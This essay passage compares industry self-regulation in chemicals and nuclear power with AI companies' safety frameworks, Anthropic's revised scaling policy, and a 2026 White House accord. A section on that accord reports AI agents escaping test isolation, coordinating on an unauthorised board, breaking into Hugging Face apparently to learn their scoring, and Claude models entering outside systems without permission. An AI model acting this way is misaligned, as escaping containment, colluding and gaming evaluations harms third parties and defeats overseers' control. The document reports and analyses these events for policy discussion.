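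The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents only by encouraging companies to join, which is debatable because equipment that controls emissions may also prevent dangerous leaks. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

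A programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its equipment, so managers have good reason to use safety advice from other firms. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. If this explanation is right, Responsible Care worked best where companies already wanted the result, and an outside check mattered more for pollution.

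### Outside certification

Responsible Care gradually added checks. In 1996 it introduced a voluntary peer review, which looked at whether a company had suitable management systems but did not measure its emissions or legal compliance. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005.

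By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his study with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

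Critics had asked for certification, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that it made no measurable difference to emissions. They compared members' plants before and after certification was introduced with plants outside the programme. Li, Khanna and Vidovic made the same comparison for accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and also found no significant effect.

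| Study | Plants and years | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Members cut emissions more slowly in one model, with no clear difference in another |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership prevented 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year |
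| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no discernible effect on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no significant effect on accidents |

The auditors certified that a company had procedures for setting goals and checking progress, but a company could have these and still pollute heavily. INPO's inspectors watched operators at work and compared one plant with another. An independent auditor who checks only the paperwork may therefore achieve less than a knowledgeable colleague who checks the plant. Failure to find an effect does not prove that there was none, but two studies that measured different outcomes make a large effect unlikely.

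### What happened to public opinion

The chemical industry started Responsible Care largely because people disliked the industry. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries the public thought unsafe or unable to control themselves. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%, according to CMA figures reported by King and Lenox. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, but those living within a few miles of a plant did, which suggests that local contact could affect a company's reputation in a way that a national programme could not.

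These polls help explain why companies wanted the programme, but they end too soon to show whether it worked. The programme's leaders evidently thought the problem remained in 2002, since they presented certification as a way to increase credibility and public confidence. King and Lenox also identify a weakness in the original motive. Chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can try to improve through publicity without reducing pollution, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they live on.

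In CBS News polls, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in 1977, but only 46% did just after the Three Mile Island accident. Support fell to 34% in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, although INPO was by then inspecting American plants. It recovered to 57% by 2008, then dropped to 43% in March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Gallup, which asks a different question, found that 44% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2016 and 61% in 2025.

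Accidents abroad, which INPO could not prevent, moved these figures sharply. The later rise is also hard to credit to INPO, because American plants had already been running well for many years before 2016. Energy prices and concern about the climate probably mattered more. The clean record may have helped by giving people no new reason for alarm at home, but it did not revive the industry's growth. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment described nuclear power as an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider", and utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades afterwards. Public opinion cannot fully explain this, because high costs and weak growth in electricity demand also contributed.

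### Candour in private

INPO's supporters argue that its inspections work because they are confidential. They say that if opponents and customers can't read the report, a utility will describe its mistakes more openly and an inspector can be blunter about a chief executive. Pate's letter supports the claim about inspectors, since few people would write so harshly about a company in a public document. It gives less support to the claim about utilities, because Philadelphia Electric's managers played down their problems even in private and resisted showing INPO the evidence.

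In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had given the commission in confidence. The NRC feared that INPO would stop cooperating if it released them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them secret. Pate's letter did become public, although he had marked it "private & confidential". The NRC's copy carries the stamp of a freedom-of-information request.

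The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept its findings secret so that operators would be candid. This secrecy was easier to accept because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its own findings, which gave the public at least some accountability. In the chemical industry, the law made companies publish their emissions, so outsiders could discover that a well-regarded programme was not reducing them. Nobody outside the nuclear industry can test INPO in the same way. AI companies now face a similar choice over how much the auditors they have promised should be allowed to publish.

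The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and Camacho reports that Nieh has justified many of the agency's changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO may well deserve that confidence, but if the NRC inspects less, the public will have to rely more on INPO's inspections, whose results it cannot see.

### INPO as a model for AI

Several writers have suggested that AI companies should copy the nuclear industry. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation, where industry bodies helped to improve safety. The essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* discusses a scheme in which Anthropic let selected organisations test a powerful model before its release. It cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a precedent for an industry-wide body and lists four conditions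 for credible self-governance: expert and independent assessment, serious consequences for staying out, broad membership, and a regulator, insurer or court that gives the judgments force.

INPO met most of these conditions, though it was only partly independent, because the utilities it inspected had created it and lent it staff. It also had advantages that AI companies would find hard to reproduce. In the 1980s most utilities sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by state regulators, so one utility could lend an engineer to another without losing customers. Only a few dozen utilities ran reactors, their reactors were broadly similar, and they agreed on what they were trying to prevent. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector lent by a rival would see valuable secrets.

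Lawfare prefers the model that American stockbrokers use, in which an industry body writes binding rules and a government agency can approve or change them. It notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. INPO also lacks statutory authority, but its members need a licence from the NRC to operate a reactor.

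New nuclear companies are now testing how far INPO's system depends on the older utilities' shared interests. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor and have not seen what INPO did for the existing plants. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, which is in the pilot, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework and that he first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. TerraPower, which was not in the pilot, has since become the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

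## The safety rules AI laboratories wrote for themselves

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies wrote most of the early safety rules for their most advanced systems, called frontier models. In 2017 some of their researchers endorsed broad ethical principles. In 2023 and 2024 the companies made promises to governments, and most then published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Unlike the nuclear operators, the companies began writing rules before any disaster and without an agency that licensed their work.

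### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had met in 1975. More than 100 people attended by invitation. According to FLI, they included AI researchers from universities and companies, and specialists in economics, law, ethics and philosophy. FLI posted recordings of talks only when the speakers agreed.

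The organisers drafted the principles before the conference. The Future of Life Institute explains that they looked for common ground in existing reports on AI, surveyed the people they had invited and then heavily revised the list. At the conference, small groups discussed the wording, and the organisers then polled everyone and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported. This was more orderly than the hurried votes of 1975, but a 90% rule favours wording that hardly anyone objects to. Thousands of people later signed the 23 surviving principles, but signing did not require anyone to report on compliance.

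Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute copied the worst features of the 1975 meeting. They say it shut out the public, strengthened the industry's control over AI policy and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. Well-known critics who study the harm AI already does, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. Blue and Hogan also quote Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 meeting, who warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for the Asilomar approach.

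The charge of exclusion is well supported, since the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* itself describes the organisation's conferences as "invite-only". The charge about longtermism is weaker. Only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues, while 13 concern ethics and values, including privacy and shared prosperity. The institute also did not simply serve the industry, since in March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. The biologists of 1974 had kept to their moratorium, but the AI laboratories were competing for customers and investors.

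### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to have testers try to make their models misbehave before release, to share information about dangers with each other and with government, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Other commitments covered labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what models could and could not do, and research on bias, privacy and children's safety. The promises were to last until laws covered the same subjects.

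At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further on the most severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories. Each promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if the company could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies.

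These promises were still self-regulation, although they looked like co-regulation because ministers and officials announced them. No public authority could approve the companies' thresholds, inspect their tests or punish a company that broke its promises.

### How one framework works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the third major version of its framework. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon of a known kind that could cause catastrophic damage.

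It is difficult to test how much biological risk a model poses. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it explained that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions well might still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

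In May 2025 Anthropic decided this doubt was enough reason to activate its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Separate AI programs, called classifiers, screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The company also vets customers who want exemptions, pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and guards the model weights against theft.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, with some redactions, in which its own experts assess the remaining danger. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and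 the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway.

An outside expert must review the report only if the model can compress two years of AI progress into one and the published version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. A separate outside audit, held about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. The chemical industry's certification, which had no measurable effect, was limited in the same way.

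Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, and must consult the trust but does not need its agreement. According to Anthropic's version log, the company had revised the new text three times by 26 May 2026. Anthropic is unusually open about its failures in the log. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Having missed its own deadline, the company extended the interval to six months in its new policy, arguing plausibly that rushed tests were worse tests.

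### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release models able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed this commitment. It now lists the stronger safeguards that future models would need as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow them on its own. It kept its existing protections and promised to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that the model was safe, or if all its close competitors had strong safety measures that it could not yet match.

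Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology develops, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone and American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to put in place. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

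In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a less obvious reason for the change. He thinks the old rules distorted the company's judgement of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a very expensive response or a pause, so staff had a reason to conclude that it had not. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the timing to Pentagon pressure on Anthropic, but Karnofsky writes that he had been arguing for the change for about a year.

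Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They still see a loss, because the old commitment made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a real pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. Admitting a high risk in a report while defending the release is unlikely to have the same effect. Chris Painter, director of the AI testing group METR, warned of "frog-boiling", in which a company without firm limits gradually talks itself into accepting more danger.

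The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes a senior employee who insisted in an earlier online discussion that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and scolded a critic for doubting it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gained goodwill from this impression and did little to correct it. Karnofsky replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the previous version had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the policy look more binding than it was. Mowshowitz points out that the clause read like a provision for emergencies, while the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first.

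Karnofsky may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little. That would make the old commitment a poor promise, but it does not help outsiders judge how far to trust the next one. When the 14-day limit began to restrict British embryo researchers, they had to ask Parliament for a longer one, whereas Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to change its commitment. The company seems to recognise the problem, since its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety arguments. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation.

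### Scoring the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none of the 16 received credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

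These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company can have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not require publication. Some scores were too generous, though, because companies that made no images or sound got full marks for labelling them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that promotes stricter risk management, scored the texts of 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework, in a version before the 2026 rewrite, scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company promised in its framework to let outside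 evaluators publish their findings without interference. In its new policy, Anthropic promises this to its external reviewers, except for confidential information.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of the three internal councils responsible for oversight and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. If several companies make this comparison, each can lower its standards because the others have.

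By July 2026, the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to an outside review reported in Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). That month the Future of Life Institute, which had written the 2017 principles, published its latest AI Safety Index, in which seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan (2026) reports in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led in five of the six areas but that the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole did badly on existential threats.

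Anthropic came first or second in all three assessments. Its rank is probably more informative than its scores, since the graders chose how strict to be. But a high score may not mean that a company's models cause less harm. Economists could compare the chemical industry's promises with a public register of emissions, but nobody had an equivalent record for AI companies.

### Could participants overrule a company?

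Some AI companies have asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The public's version overlapped by about half with Anthropic's, and the company trained an experimental model on the public's version. It later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution of a model it sold.

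OpenAI paid teams to invent and test ways of gathering public opinion, but said from the start that the results would not bind it. In 2025 it also surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and adopted some of their suggestions. Meta and Stanford University held discussions in which participants heard from experts and debated proposals.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Could it overrule the company? |
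|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | No |
| OpenAI's democratic-input grants, 2023–24 | Ten teams with $100,000 each | Methods for consulting the public | No |
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Appointed experts and public figures | Posts on Meta's platforms | Yes, on individual posts only |

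Meta's Oversight Board is the exception because its charter requires Meta to follow its rulings on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. In its first set of decisions, in January 2021, the board overturned four of the company's five choices. Its general policy recommendations are only advisory, and it has no authority over how Meta trains its AI models or when it releases them.

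Abiri thinks court-like procedures of this kind can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but cannot justify how much power the company has over public speech. The same objection applies to a constitution for an AI model, however carefully a company writes it. The Cambridge review board of 1976 was also only advisory, but it advised an elected council. AI companies asked the public about a chatbot's manners and values, but decided for themselves which dangers should stop a release.

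### Which risks count

The companies' rules covered less as they became more precise. The 2017 principles mentioned privacy, human dignity and the sharing of wealth, and the White House commitments included bias and children's safety. The Seoul commitments focused on severe risks. The frameworks that followed mostly deal with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control.

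People outside the laboratories often raise other subjects, including jobs, children, the data centres companies are building near their homes, and the concentration of power in a few firms. No framework sets a level of unemployment at which a company must delay a release, or covers whether a town wants a data centre. Anthropic's policy partly addresses concentration of power. It discusses AI that could rapidly upset the global balance of power, and recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's own chief executive from misusing a model. But it covers only the danger of misuse and leaves out the ordinary commercial power of a successful AI company.

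Anthropic says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that its usage rules and research on social effects deal with other concerns. There is a good case for this focus, because a catastrophe might be irreversible and companies therefore cannot rely on learning from accidents as aviation did. A narrow rule is also easier to test. An expert can at least examine whether a model helps novices make weapons, whereas nobody can say when a company has broken the 2017 principle that AI should benefit as many people as possible.

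Blue and Hogan object that talk of future catastrophes distracts from the harm AI already causes and from the companies responsible. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it does not show that the catastrophic risks are small, and a company could work on both present and future harms. The narrow scope becomes a bigger problem when a company presents its framework as its answer to public concern about AI. As with GM crops in Europe, a safety assessment cannot settle arguments about subjects it leaves out. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about nerve gas does little to address a parent's worry about what a chatbot tells a child.

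### From company policy to law

Governments have turned some of these norms into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office.

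These laws are closer to meta-regulation than to detailed state control, since the companies still write much of the content. They also adopted the companies' view of which risks matter, so the frameworks now have legal backing mainly for those risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes or a model that evades control. The European code requires companies to assess the risks of weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Other laws deal with privacy, employment and children.

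Neither California nor the EU turned the promise to pause into a general legal duty. Anthropic now meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework, so its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework under California's SB 53. A vague promise will be hard to enforce, which gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "would". Companies can also change the text without anyone's permission, although SB 53 requires them to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days if the change is material.

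## The 2026 White House accord on AI and the public response

In July 2026, about six months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the test measured how well they could find and exploit security flaws. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The testing group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

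The break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", was one of several incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta reported an incident of its own. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the attack and that the company had ignored them. Insiders at Bristol had also seen the danger and been unable to get anyone to act.

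The White House first responded in private, meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

### Four companies back a possible pause

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the measure without waiting for anyone else. That weekend Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, endorsed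 a potential pause in AI development. Global markets dipped the following Monday.

Critics quickly accused the companies of serving themselves. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes the objection by the White House adviser David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. Sacks and other officials called the push for oversight "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Anthropic was also about to file for a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but noted that his proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long term.

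Baker's view seems the fairest. A pause could protect the leading companies from competitors and also reduce a real danger, so their benefit does not show that the danger is invented. Some critics also had a stake in the outcome, since some businesses use cheap open models, mostly Chinese, that governments might restrict in a serious slowdown. Amodei's offer to admit evaluators unilaterally is better evidence of good faith than the joint endorsement of a pause, because it placed a burden on Anthropic alone.

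The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 also had interests, including a patent application that few outsiders knew about, but admirers still treat their moratorium as a model of responsibility. In 2026 the companies' financial interests were obvious to everyone, so an offer to hold back looked to many people like a business strategy, whatever the companies intended.

### The accord of 29 September

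Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord's four-point plan is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build their own models, did not sign.

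The accord had no timetable, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had set up under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table combines Mascellino's account of the four commitments with the dates in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
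|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
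| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, but *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that the pact left enforcement in question. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Earlier on the day of the accord, however, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology.

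Outside experts disagreed about the accord. In NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the engineer Shri Narayanan said it tried to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague at the University of Southern California, the computer scientist Robin Jia, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation. The companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to. Zuckerberg answered that the accord was only a start.

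The accord is still self-regulation, although the president signed it. Zuckerberg said the company leaders drafted the list of principles themselves, and no public authority can approve the companies' standards or punish a breach. The task force comes closer to a public check. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk and put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of creating a system for laboratories to report security incidents. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the warning depended on powers the government already had.

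The accord is also much narrower than the public's complaints. The White House meeting was supposed to address Americans' fears about AI, and NPR describes bipartisan grassroots opposition to the data centres that companies are building near people's homes. None of the four commitments covers data centres, jobs or children. Trump said separately that the executives had agreed to ease the opposition by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to lower energy costs, and predicted that data centres would become "very popular". That may help some towns, but it gives residents no say in whether a data centre is built.

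### Who counts as an independent auditor

The promise of an external auditor is probably the accord's most important, because it is the only one of the four that brings in someone from outside the company. It also matches the preference for independent experts among respondents to the Navigator poll, although the accord does not define independence.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, explains the gap in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article for Fortune. Two companies could both keep the promise while one hired a rigorous examiner and the other hired the firm that had designed its controls. An auditor could also accept a narrow assignment, find nothing wrong and leave customers believing the whole system was safe. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. Schellman sells such audits and would gain from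 these rules, but the chemical industry's experience with narrow certification suggests her examples are sound.

Much of the dispute concerns METR, which has tested models for several laboratories and which Amodei named as a possible evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. Part of the evidence of closeness is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

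Olson reports that sceptics in the industry also point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, which they think would make METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. Safety organisations often employ former laboratory staff, use the companies' models for free in their research, and take money from donors worried about human extinction. Many of those donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the field. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to the movement.

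On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, so it was letting outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

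Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers will lose little if they remove only technical details that would help an attacker, but will have to take METR's word for a critical conclusion if the evidence behind it is removed.

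The argument soon spread from METR to the whole field. In November the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies, which asked the companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replied that the forum's own members were closely tied to the industry through donors and staff. For example, the head of one member organisation had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, and a METR board member had been a founding adviser to another evaluator.

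People involved in the forum answered by pointing him to their detailed rules on independence. In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman listed what he considered loopholes in those rules. He says the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that no disclosure rule can deal with an evaluator's fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report.

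That fear is the most serious problem, and it would exist even without social ties between METR and Anthropic. Dame Janet Smith had the same worry about the General Medical Council's disciplinary panellists. The social ties are harder to judge. They could make an evaluator lenient, but the critics have not identified a finding that METR softened, and its report on the OpenAI agents was unflattering. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned at a laboratory or alongside people who did. The nuclear operators' institute also borrowed inspectors from the industry, but a federal regulator inspected the same plants.

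An accountancy or consulting firm would have different conflicts of interest. Accenture, for example, announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Rules on ownership and recent employment would remove the worst cases, but an auditor's independence would be much more secure if someone other than the company being audited chose and paid the auditor and guaranteed its access.

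### What the polls found before and after

Distrust of AI companies long predates the accord. In August 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Slightly more, 62%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. At the time, there had been no pause proposal or mass break-in by AI agents, and Anthropic still promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

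British opinion was similar. In January 2025, YouGov interviewed more than 2,000 adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter rules. Time reported that only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation, and 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release. ControlAI chose the questions, and few people would tell a pollster they opposed proof of safety. The trust figure is stronger evidence because it is so low.

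The 2026 Quinnipiac poll described at the start found the same two attitudes among Americans. Its question about safety standards has an advantage over YouGov's because it included a drawback, slower development. But it did not specify how much slower development would be, or whether the respondent's own job or savings might suffer.

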